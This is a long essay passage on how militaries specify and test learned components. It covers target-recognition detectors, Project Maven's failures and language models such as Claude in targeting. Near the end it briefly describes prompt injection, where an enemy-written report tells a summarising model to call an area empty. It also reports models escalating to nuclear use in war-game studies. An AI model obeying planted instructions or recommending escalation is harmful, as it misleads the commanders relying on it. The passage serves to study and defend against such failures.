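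Measurement is still useful despite these limits. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that reliability figures help show that a system's risks are as low as reasonably practicable. He shows that they can be obtained in at least one meaningful case, but thinks they are unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, the fixed numerical limits that others have attributed to their earlier paper. What testers can establish depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence they need. Where the evidence falls short, Littlewood and Strigini want society to decide openly whether to accept the risk, rather than have engineers claim more than they can support.

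### Aiming tests at suspected weaknesses

Testers can find some failures faster by testing suspected causes instead of sampling at random. In the logs example, they would need 373 randomly chosen trucks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error caused by logs. If someone suspects that logs are a problem, testers need only six trucks carrying logs for the same chance.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory recommends two kinds of targeted test for defence models. In one, evaluators make small changes to the inputs, such as adding noise. In the other, they test the model on data that differ more and more from its training data and measure how quickly performance declines. A gradual decline gives users more warning than a sudden one.

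Targeted tests depend on the testers' ability to guess where the model is weak. A clean result means that one suspicion was wrong, or that the test was too small to confirm it. Testers also cannot treat the average result as the error rate in service. If half of the targeted tests involve trucks carrying logs, the average error rate will be about 20 per cent even for a region where such trucks are rare. The testers would have to weight each result by how often its condition occurs, which again requires an estimate of the traffic.

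### Counting evidence from before the test

The zero-error rule doesn't use anything the engineers knew before testing. Bayesian methods start with a stated degree of belief and update it as results arrive. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) apply them to self-driving cars, which would have to drive an infeasible number of miles to show through road tests alone that accidents are rare enough. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only limited beliefs, and pessimistic assumptions fill in the rest.

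Suppose the drone's engineers are 90 per cent sure that its detector mislabels no more than 0.1 per cent of trucks. A conservative calculation assigns the remaining 10 per cent to an error rate just above the 1 per cent limit, because a detector with that rate is the unacceptable one most likely to pass the test. After 83 trucks without an error, the engineers can be 95 per cent sure that the detector meets the limit. If they had initially been only 50 per cent sure, the same 83 trucks would leave them 68 per cent sure, and they would need 326 trucks without an error to reach 95 per cent.

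The saving therefore depends on how well the engineers can justify their initial belief. One piece of evidence is the supplier's record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, after *n* successes in *n* earlier projects, someone with no other information can expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Nine successes give 91 per cent, but only if the projects are comparable, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity between software products. Nine detectors that worked in deserts may be weak evidence that a tenth will work in forests.

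Littlewood and Strigini also give an example in which testers need to show that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can run it for only 1,000. They found that the testers would essentially have to believe the claim before they started. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a later study of self-driving cars using the conservative method, gives a more optimistic picture of intermediate cases. It reports that prior knowledge can help substantially when the design gives strong grounds to expect safety before road testing.

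### Simulated flights

Simulation reduces the time and work each trial takes. If a computer takes ten seconds to simulate a pass, it can run all 217,971 in about 25 days. The identity of every simulated vehicle is already known, so nobody has to label the images. Testers can also stage events that would be too dangerous or rare to film.

In a simulated test, engineers model the scene and the camera using established physics, such as the way haze scatters light, and run the real detector on the resulting images. Because the detector itself is not modelled, simulation does not supply the missing theory of how it behaves between test points. The simulated images must also resemble real ones in every respect that affects the detector, including sensor noise, lens blur and video-link compression. If the simulator draws haze as a uniform grey layer but real haze thickens near the ground, the detector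 may pass thousands of simulated trials and fail outdoors.

Testers can check this by recreating real flights in the simulator and comparing the detector's answers truck by truck. Matching the overall error rate is not enough, since the detector might fail on different trucks for different reasons. A close match in summer does not validate simulated snow. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) recommends simulated data for situations where real data are insufficient or too hard to collect, but testers also have the least real data there to check the simulation against.

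Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the testing equipment and the method of judging answers had become more important as a result. More runs do not remove these doubts. If engineers think there is a one in ten chance that the simulated haze is misleading, and have no other evidence about haze, that chance is still one in ten after a million runs without a failure.

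*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* proposes combining simulations and live tests of differing realism throughout development. A programme could search for weaknesses in simulation, then use live flights to test the conditions that looked worst. This uses both kinds of test well, but the live flights would also have to include some conditions in which the simulation showed no problem, because an inaccurate simulator could fail to reveal a real weakness.

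### Recording how the system decided

Engineers cannot tell from a list of passes and failures why the detector made a mistake. Porter and colleagues recommend that systems record their own inputs, outputs and, where possible, intermediate steps. If the original image was saved, engineers can edit the logs or the mud out of it and rerun the detector to find out which caused the error.

Recordings from exercises and missions also give testers a sample of real use, which a test range cannot supply. Porter and colleagues suggest starting with a system's least risky function under supervision, while the system records what it would have done in its riskier functions. The detector, for example, could process video without showing its boxes to the operator, and engineers could later compare its output with what was there. This requires establishing what was there, which may be impossible for a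 vehicle filmed once behind enemy lines. The recordings also cover only missions already flown.

Intermediate steps are harder to interpret. In an ordinary neural network, it is unclear which of the many internal values an engineer should record. Porter and colleagues therefore favour designs divided into stages whose outputs people can understand. If one stage outlined the vehicle and another classified it, testers could see which had failed. The designers would have to choose this structure early, and the buyer would need contractual rights to the data.

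The records also need protection. An enemy who obtained them could partly reconstruct how the detector works, and one who altered them could corrupt its later training and tests.

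## Failures in conditions the requirement did not name

The example drone's requirement limits the loss of performance only for the disturbances in the list *D*, which covers haze, image blur and a low sun, but not dust. A detector could therefore meet the requirement whether it worked perfectly in dust or labelled every civilian truck in a dust storm as an armoured vehicle.

Requirements for bridges and battery software can't name every condition either, but engineers can use physics or read the code to work out what will happen in the conditions left out. The buyer of a learned component has to hope that a model that performs well in the listed conditions has learned something that also holds elsewhere. There is little basis for this hope, because the same training process can produce many models that score equally well in the listed conditions and behave differently in others.

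### Equal scores from different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examine this problem in machine-learning pipelines, the whole procedures that turn training data into finished models. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many models that score equally well on test data resembling the training data. The equation *x* + *y* = 10 is underspecified in the same sense, because it has many solutions and no basis for choosing among them.

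Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, infected people pass on a disease at a rate *β* (beta) and stay infectious for *T* days on average. While almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people, *I*, changes at this rate:

d*I*/d*t* ≈ (*β* − 1/*T*) × *I*

Forecasters can therefore estimate only the difference between *β* and 1/*T* from early case counts. If that difference is 0.1 per day, a *β* of 0.3 with 5 infectious days and a *β* of 0.15 with 20 infectious days both fit the counts. But the first pair gives a peak of about 6 per cent of the population infected, and the second about 30 per cent. In the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, the forecast depended on the computer's starting guess for the infectious period. More case counts from the same early weeks would hardly help, so forecasters need other evidence, such as medical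 data on how long patients stay infectious.

Image classifiers have millions of adjustable numbers instead of two. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on the ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the model's starting values. On the standard test, the copies classified 75.9 per cent of images correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal a particular weakness. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the standard test barely predicted its score on the pixelated images.

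The researchers also tested the copies on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The copies' accuracy varied only about twice as much as on the standard test. But any two copies gave different answers for an average of 51 per cent of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25 per cent of standard images from the same categories. Copies with similar overall accuracy can therefore differ in which objects they recognise.

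Chance in training explains only a small part of these failures. The copies lost 56 points on average when the images were pixelated, and the differences between copies were small compared with that loss. Those differences matter most when a supplier retrains a model. Suppose the supplier finds that the drone's detector works in dust, then retrains it on the same data with a new random seed. The new version could match the old one on every test in the contract and still do worse in dust. The buyer therefore has to collect new evidence about conditions outside the contract for each version.

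A change of camera can also expose differences between versions of a model. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, again varying only a random element. The versions performed alike on the standard test of 3,712 images. Their accuracy varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data, and the smaller sample did not easily explain the increase. Two of the versions also gave similarly reliable probabilities for images from the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth. Ten versions and one new camera type are a narrow basis for a general estimate, but armed forces change sensors too, and upgrading the drone's camera could expose similar differences.

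This problem also affects models simpler than large neural networks. The researchers built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic data. The models performed similarly on people from the mainly British population that supplied the training data. Their performance varied far more on other people in the same database, and a model's result for the first group was only weakly related to its result for the second.

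### Learning the wrong feature

A model can also perform well by relying on a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not in use. The mud in the earlier drone example was a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous.

An ordinary test could miss this failure. Suppose a test set contains 100 cancerous lesions, 90 of them marked in ink, and 900 harmless ones, 9 of them marked. A model that labels a lesion cancerous only when it is marked gets 981 of the 1,000 cases right and finds 90 per cent of the cancers. In a clinic with the same mix of lesions, where no doctor has yet marked any, the model finds none of the cancers. Its accuracy is still 90 per cent, because it labels every lesion harmless and 90 per cent of them are.

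Further training on similar photographs would not remove this shortcut. The ink records a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information missing from the photograph, so a model that ignored the ink would score worse on the test. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and would expect every version of the model to share it. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a model could score just as well without the shortcut, but nothing in the training data favours that better solution. The mud is an example, because a tank's shape is enough to identify it.

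The researchers found that reliance on a shortcut can depend on the random seed. They trained 100 versions of a language model to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all of them scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent on the standard test. They then tested the versions on sentences in which the wording settled the answer but stereotypes about which jobs women and men do could sway a model. The correlation between a version's association of jobs with women or men and US employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

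A buyer could use the same method on the drone. The supplier would train ten versions of the detector with different seeds, and testers would try all ten on muddy trucks. If the versions gave different answers, the training data did not determine how the detector would classify a muddy truck. If all ten mislabelled the trucks, the data probably led the detector to learn the shortcut, and the supplier would need photographs of other combinations. If all ten were correct, the buyer could be more confident about mud, but the method only checks conditions that the testers have thought of.

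D'Amour and colleagues want developers to write down the behaviour an application needs, test for it explicitly and find ways to steer training towards it. They add that this need not reduce a model's ordinary score, since better-behaved models are often among those that already score well. A contract could therefore practically demand this, but the requirement would have to be extended one condition at a time.

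### What has happened in military systems

The best-known American example involved a change in viewing angle. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The news site Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had performed well with data from a sensor that searched for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanted angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, and Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

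Simpson was more concerned that the program remained confident. Many models attach a probability to each answer, and an operator can rely on that probability only if answers marked 90 per cent are right about nine times in ten. Simpson said that the program "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". If that describes its average stated confidence, an operator who believed it would expect 10 errors in 100 answers and get 75. The retinal models had a similar problem on a smaller scale, as their probabilities also became less consistent when the camera was unfamiliar.

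Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the result justified abandoning the technology. His account doesn't establish which change caused the failure, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. It also omits the number of trials and the program's earlier accuracy. It is still a clear warning about acceptance tests, because the program would have passed a test that used only the first sensor.

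A second case is an anecdote. Phil Root, a deputy director at the US research agency DARPA, told it to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, and Task and Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) retells it from Scharre's book. Engineers were developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. For six days, Marines walked in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the sensor undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind a fir tree he had stripped.

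The developers wanted the system to detect people, but their data mostly showed people walking. Nobody reported how often the system detected an ordinary walking Marine that day, so there is no baseline. Scharre cautioned that the result did not represent what AI could do in 2023. The Marines were trying to deceive the system, but unlike KataGo's attackers, they took a day and did not train a program to do it.

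More evidence comes from Project Maven, which the US military started in 2017 to find objects in drone video and later extended to satellite images. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson published a history of the project in 2026, based on hundreds of interviews. According to a review of the book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), the models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The difference in background is a plausible cause, but clothing, camera height and weather could have differed too. The review also does not define "success". Independent researchers would find such figures hard to check, because Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years (Kraus 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*).

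Maven's early errors were cruder. In Somalia in 2017, its algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses, and more than half of their detections were wrong, according to Kraus. Manson describes another fault in an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). The software analysed each video frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off as it found and lost the same object. Analysts found this so distracting that they soon stopped using the software. A requirement for per-frame accuracy would have missed this problem. The illustrative drone's requirement partly addresses it by counting only labels that stay on the screen for a second.

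Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 put Maven in another unfamiliar setting. Its algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). US forces collected more satellite images, and technology companies retrained the algorithms overnight, partly on pictures of the Russian column heading for Kyiv. The new versions began to find vehicles. Kraus reports that by May a US Army corps was frequently using Maven to pass possible targets to Ukraine, as many as 267 in one day.

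That is a real recovery, but the figure of 267 counts what the Americans sent, correct or not. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it still produced ten false detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, analysts searching 100 square kilometres would have to dismiss 1,000 false detections.

Evidence on AI inside the drones themselves is thinner. Sofia and colleagues cite an association between AI-enabled navigation in Ukraine and substantially better mission effectiveness, but navigating to a place is a different task from recognising a target there. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warn that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another, and the same caution applies to successes. On recognition, a Ukrainian weapon maker told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting is effective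 in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". He has a commercial interest in the technology, so the limit he states is more informative than his praise, but it is still one manufacturer's judgement rather than a measured hit rate.

Manson reports that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the autonomous drones the United States is developing. Engineers adapted Maven's algorithms to run on drones and gave them large amounts of data on Chinese ships, and the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. She attributes this partly to late deliveries, rivalry between organisations and the difficulty of fitting software to many kinds of drone, so unfamiliar conditions are only one possible explanation for the poor results.

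Commanders who reject an imperfect detector often have to rely on a tired analyst instead. In one case from Manson's book, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a US drone strike. When the Maven team later ran its software on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. A commander could reasonably use a detector that performs badly in some places if it helps this much in others, provided somebody knows where it performs badly.

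### A gap older than machine learning

Hand-coded software can also fail when a war differs from the one its designers expected. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. Ten days later, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

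A British board of inquiry into the first incident found several contributing causes, including a probable failure of the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly. The Patriot's classification rule also contributed because it was much broader than the threat from Iraq required. Programmers had based the rule on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The US Defense Science Board later noted that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, flights by friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missile attacks by about 4,000 to one.

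The Patriot's designers and the drone's buyers both have to forecast the conditions they put in a specification. A wrong forecast is easier to find and correct in the Patriot because its rule is written down. Investigators could examine the rule, see why a Tornado might satisfy it and recommend a narrower one. Anyone who compared the rule with the aircraft expected over Kuwait could have seen the mistake before the war. The illustrative detector has no written rule to compare with the conditions in the next theatre. Its supplier could correct an error on muddy trucks by retraining, but could not be sure that the new version behaved as before in every other unlisted condition.

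### Whether more varied data solve the problem

Many of these failures come from small or uniform training sets, and six days of data on walking Marines was a very small one. Defenders of machine learning can reply that pretraining now gives developers a better starting point. In pretraining, developers train a model on a huge, varied collection of images before adapting it to its task with a smaller set.

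D'Amour and colleagues measured the benefit with 30 versions of BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on about 300 million images. The table compares it with ResNet-50, which was trained only on ImageNet. Figures in brackets are standard deviations across versions, in percentage points. The degraded images are at the highest severity.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
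| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

BiT gained 10 points on standard images and more than 40 on blurred ones, so the improvement was largest where the older model was weakest. This is strong evidence that brittleness is not a fixed property of learned models. But BiT was also a larger model, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of more data from that of size. Both models are old, and developers have since pretrained vision models on billions of images, so today's gaps may well be narrower.

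The BiT versions still differed from one another outside the standard test. Their standard deviation was 1.9 points on low-contrast images, compared with 0.1 on standard images. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that as models grow, underspecification may account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

The gains may have come from BiT learning features of objects that survive blur, or its 300 million pretraining images may have included so many blurred ones that blur was no longer unfamiliar. In the second case, the model's domain has grown, but it is no better at handling conditions it has not seen. An experimenter could check by removing blurred images from the pretraining data, training again and repeating the test. If the gain disappeared, it came from having seen blur.

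A buyer who only wants the drone to work in blur can ignore this question, because the detector finds the tank either way, but the explanation matters for the next condition. The American response in Ukraine shows the limits of a larger domain. Retraining worked because somebody had noticed the failure, satellites could photograph the tanks, and a long column of them was standing on a road. *Point, click, destroy* reports that training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and that in 2021 and 2022 the Maven team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

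General image collections are also likely to help more with some military conditions than with others. Snow, rain and camera shake appear in civilian photographs, but Chinese and Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to photograph than pedestrians, as Defense One observes. Military archives may hold plenty of overhead imagery but little from other angles. A military may also no longer have data it once collected. When the Maven team wanted to train an algorithm to find submarines, it discovered that the US Navy's submarine-hunting aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission.

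Conditions in the field can also change too slowly for anyone to notice when to collect new data. The National Academies cite a changing landscape in satellite images, dirt building up on a sensor and an update to the sensor's software. They expect the Air Force's requirements-driven tests to reveal such effects once performance falls below the required level. That is a fair defence of the existing process, but only if testers repeat the tests under the changed conditions and still know the right answers.

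### Whether a requirement can cover the unforeseen

Most of the conditions in these cases were foreseeable. Planners could have listed snow and tanks for Ukraine, jungle for the Philippines, and views from directly above as well as from the side for aircraft. A programme can reduce failures to list or supply such conditions by asking people who know the region, the sensor and the enemy.

Buyers can go further by keeping some test conditions secret. The drone's testers might choose dust, smoke from burning crops and a new camera, and tell the supplier only that the test will include three conditions outside the training data. The supplier then cannot prepare for each one and has a reason to build a detector that handles unfamiliar conditions in general. The eye-disease study similarly tested models on a type of camera that was not in their training data.

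Such a test measures performance in conditions that are new to the model but known to the people who chose them. Suppose the detector passes in dust, in smoke and with the new camera. The buyer has some reason to expect a pass in fine volcanic ash, which resembles dust, but much less reason to expect one when an enemy fields a vehicle with an unfamiliar shape. The buyer cannot calculate a confidence level for unforeseen conditions. The calculation with 299 trucks assumed a random sample of the trucks the drone will meet, and nobody can randomly sample conditions that nobody has foreseen.

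An unforeseen condition can change which output is correct as well as how the image looks. Maven's algorithms performed poorly on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Under the illustrative requirement, the detector must find 90 per cent of armoured vehicles, but the requirement does not specify whether a burnt-out hull counts as one. An intelligence officer counting losses would want the detector to flag the hull, but an artillery officer choosing targets would not. A tester could not mark either output wrong until somebody amended the requirement.

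No detector could meet a requirement to answer correctly for every possible input. If an enemy builds a decoy that produces exactly the same image as a real tank, the detector must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. If fog hides a vehicle completely, the image contains nothing to recognise. Requirements for unforeseen conditions therefore have to be about something other than correct recognition.

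A buyer could require the system to signal when its surroundings are unfamiliar, but this works only if software can detect novelty. The buyer could also limit what the system may do with a wrong answer, for example by requiring that the drone never send a target report to an artillery unit without an operator's confirmation. Conventional software can enforce that rule regardless of what the camera records, and an engineer can check it the same way as the battery rule.

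This rule covers even conditions nobody has imagined, but it guarantees only that a person gave approval. The operator may see the same decoy in the same picture as the AI and have only seconds to judge it. Kraus quotes an officer from Manson's book who described agreeing with Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

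## Language models with no fixed task

The example drone's detector does one job, so its requirement can name the objects it must find. Defence organisations now also buy large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These are learned components that take in text and produce text. A headquarters can use the same model to summarise reports, draft supply orders and suggest targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) contrasts such models with the narrow systems the Pentagon has fielded for years, which do one task and stay fixed.

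It is hard to write a requirement with a target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance for a language model with no fixed task. The target is unclear because there is often no single correct output. Two good analysts would summarise the same ten reports differently. The uses also keep growing. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) describes how the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control system that grew out of Project Maven, now also handles logistics, force readiness and budgeting data. Good performance on budgeting tasks gives little evidence of how well a system will perform on intelligence tasks.

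The domain is also hard to define. Engineers can limit haze by setting a minimum visibility in kilometres, but no comparable scale measures how much two wordings of a question differ. Without one, they can list individual rewordings but cannot set a limit that covers them all.

Repeating a test can also give a different result, because a language model usually picks each next word partly at random. In the earlier formula for a model's failure rate, the 0 or 1 for each input becomes a probability, *q*(*x*):

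*P*(failure) = Σ *q*(*x*) · Pr(*x*)

Testers therefore have to ask many different questions and repeat each one. If a model gets a question wrong one time in five, a single try has an 80 per cent chance of missing the fault. It takes 14 tries to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

Finally, the model that passed the test may not stay in service for long. Suppliers release new versions every few months, and since January 2026 Pentagon strategy has required adopting the newest commercial models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry conclude that testing a model once and then deploying it indefinitely no longer works.

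### Claude in the Maven Smart System

The best-known military use of a language model came in Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Breaking Defense reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the campaign used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

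Those statements concern Maven as a whole. Palantir, the contractor that builds it, lists six basic capabilities, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* shows that generative AI is only one of them. Another is computer vision, which does not need a language model. The figure of 13,000 therefore does not show how many targets involved Claude, Anthropic's language model.

Evidence about Claude comes mostly from press reports with unnamed sources. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Two sources told the Washington Post that Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them, according to Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on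 Iran*. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) says only that the military likely accessed Claude through Palantir's platforms. On 5 March, George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had not clarified how it used the model.

The claim also grew as others repeated it. The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), an account of the Post's report, gives 1,000 as the number of targets the US military struck in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in that time. The first figure is for strikes and the second is for Claude's suggestions, of which the Post's sources mentioned only hundreds.

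None of this measures reliability. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many of the model's suggestions were wrong, how many of these errors officers caught, and how well analysts would have done without the model. Breaking Defense reports that classified use of Maven rose by 89 per cent during the campaign, but this shows only that people used it more. The worst known error, a strike on a primary school in Minab on the first day, killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. US officials told the New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible, but that finding does not establish whether a language model contributed.

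The Pentagon then began moving its classified work to other suppliers after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said that the Maven work had moved "months ago". He added that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Users' preferences are useful evidence about speed and convenience but weak evidence about errors, because a user who accepts a false but fluent statement may never discover the mistake.

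### Rewording, crisis advice and invented facts

Published experiments suggest what a test of these models would have to look for. In an early study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and separators, without changing their meaning. The accuracy of one model, Llama 2 13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points.

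That model is now several generations old, and later work suggests that the scoring caused part of the problem. *Flaw or Artifact? Rethinking Prompt Sensitivity in Evaluating LLMs* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), using 12 prompt templates. Much of the variation in scores between templates came from rigid scoring rules that marked a correct answer wrong if it used unexpected words. The variation fell substantially when a second language model judged the answers by their meaning. A buyer who wants to limit the effect of rewording should first decide how to compare answers that are worded differently.

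Advice in a crisis is harder to score because there may be no right answer. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models for free-form recommendations in a simulated military crisis and measured how far the answers differed in meaning. All five gave inconsistent advice, and some recommended courses of action had almost nothing in common. For most of the models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could produce more inconsistency than the models' built-in randomness. The models tested are now old, and inconsistent advice is not necessarily wrong, since two staff officers may also disagree. But a commander who asks only once can't tell from the recommendation that another wording could have produced a very different one.

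Replacing one model with another can change the advice as well. In 2025, researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios in their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A headquarters that switched suppliers could get more aggressive options without changing its own instructions.

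The concern also applies to newer models. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when a deadline approached. The sample is small, and the models made the decisions themselves, whereas Maven reportedly advises people. The deadline effect is the more useful finding for testers because it identifies a condition that the requirement should include.

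Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark that measures how often models invent facts, which researchers call hallucination. Models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions, and invented answers about things that do not exist up to 94 per cent of the time. Those rates do not apply to summarising documents, because the short questions made the models answer from memory, while a model that summarises is given the facts.

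*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is a closer comparison. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers from four consumer assistants to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, serious sourcing faults in 31 per cent, and major inaccuracies in 20 per cent. Military systems that use curated reports and newer models may do better, but a buyer would have to measure that.

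### A requirement for one workflow

Current contract language gives testers little to measure. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes the standard clauses for buying language models that the Pentagon issued in October 2026. One principle, "truth-seeking", calls for models to prioritise factual accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty, and a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a notice about a suspect output. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reports that the White House memorandum behind the clauses does not apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it there. Truth-seeking is a reasonable aim, but by itself the principle is no more measurable than "robust in battlefield conditions" was.

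A programme can do better by writing a requirement for one workflow at a time. For example, a headquarters might want a model to summarise intelligence reports for a duty officer each morning. Like the drone example, this one and its figures are illustrative.

The intelligence staff first fix the task and its sources. The model must work only from 10 to 20 reports on one area, using nothing it learned elsewhere. Then they decide which errors matter. A wrong grid reference matters, and so does changing "possible launcher" to "launcher", but awkward phrasing doesn't. Omissions need their own limit, as missed vehicles did for the drone. The staff also want the system to flag questions that can't be answered from the reports, without declining ones that can.

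> Given 10 to 20 English-language reports on one area, the system shall produce a summary of at most 300 words and cite a report for every statement. At most 1 per cent of summaries shall contain a critical error, meaning a place, time, number, identity or degree of certainty that the cited report does not support. At least 95 per cent of summaries shall include every item that two analysts have marked as essential. These limits shall apply separately to each of ten agreed wordings of the instruction. For at least 90 per cent of report sets, each of the ten wordings shall produce a summary that includes every essential item. For at least 98 per cent of officers' questions that the reports do not answer, the system shall state that the evidence is missing. It shall state this for at most 5 per cent of questions that the reports do answer.

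The 90 per cent clause adds a requirement that the limits on each wording do not cover. If each wording omits something essential in 5 per cent of report sets, and each wording's omissions occur independently of the others', all ten wordings succeed on only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, of sets. For the other 40 per cent, what the officer learns depends on how the instruction was phrased.

Checking the requirement is slow. By the same calculation as for the civilian trucks, a test of the 1 per cent limit needs 299 report sets without a critical error. Testing each set with ten wordings produces 2,990 summaries. If an analyst takes 20 minutes to compare each summary with its sources, the work takes about 1,000 hours, or roughly a month for six analysts. A new version of the model would require the same work, and the six analysts would have to start on the day of release to meet a 30-day deadline.

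A second language model could do the comparison in minutes. But it is also a learned component, and if both models misread the same abbreviation, it will miss the error. The programme would have to check a sample of the second model's verdicts against analysts' verdicts, and repeat the check whenever either model changed.

Ordinary software can enforce part of the requirement. If the officer picks an area and presses a button, the software sends one of the agreed instructions, so nobody can use the tool to ask for a strike plan. The reports remain open-ended, however, and an enemy may have written some of the text in them. An intercepted message could contain a sentence telling the model to describe the area as empty. A list of honest rewordings does not cover this attack, so the programme needs a separate test with a red team.

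### The evaluation system the Pentagon asked for

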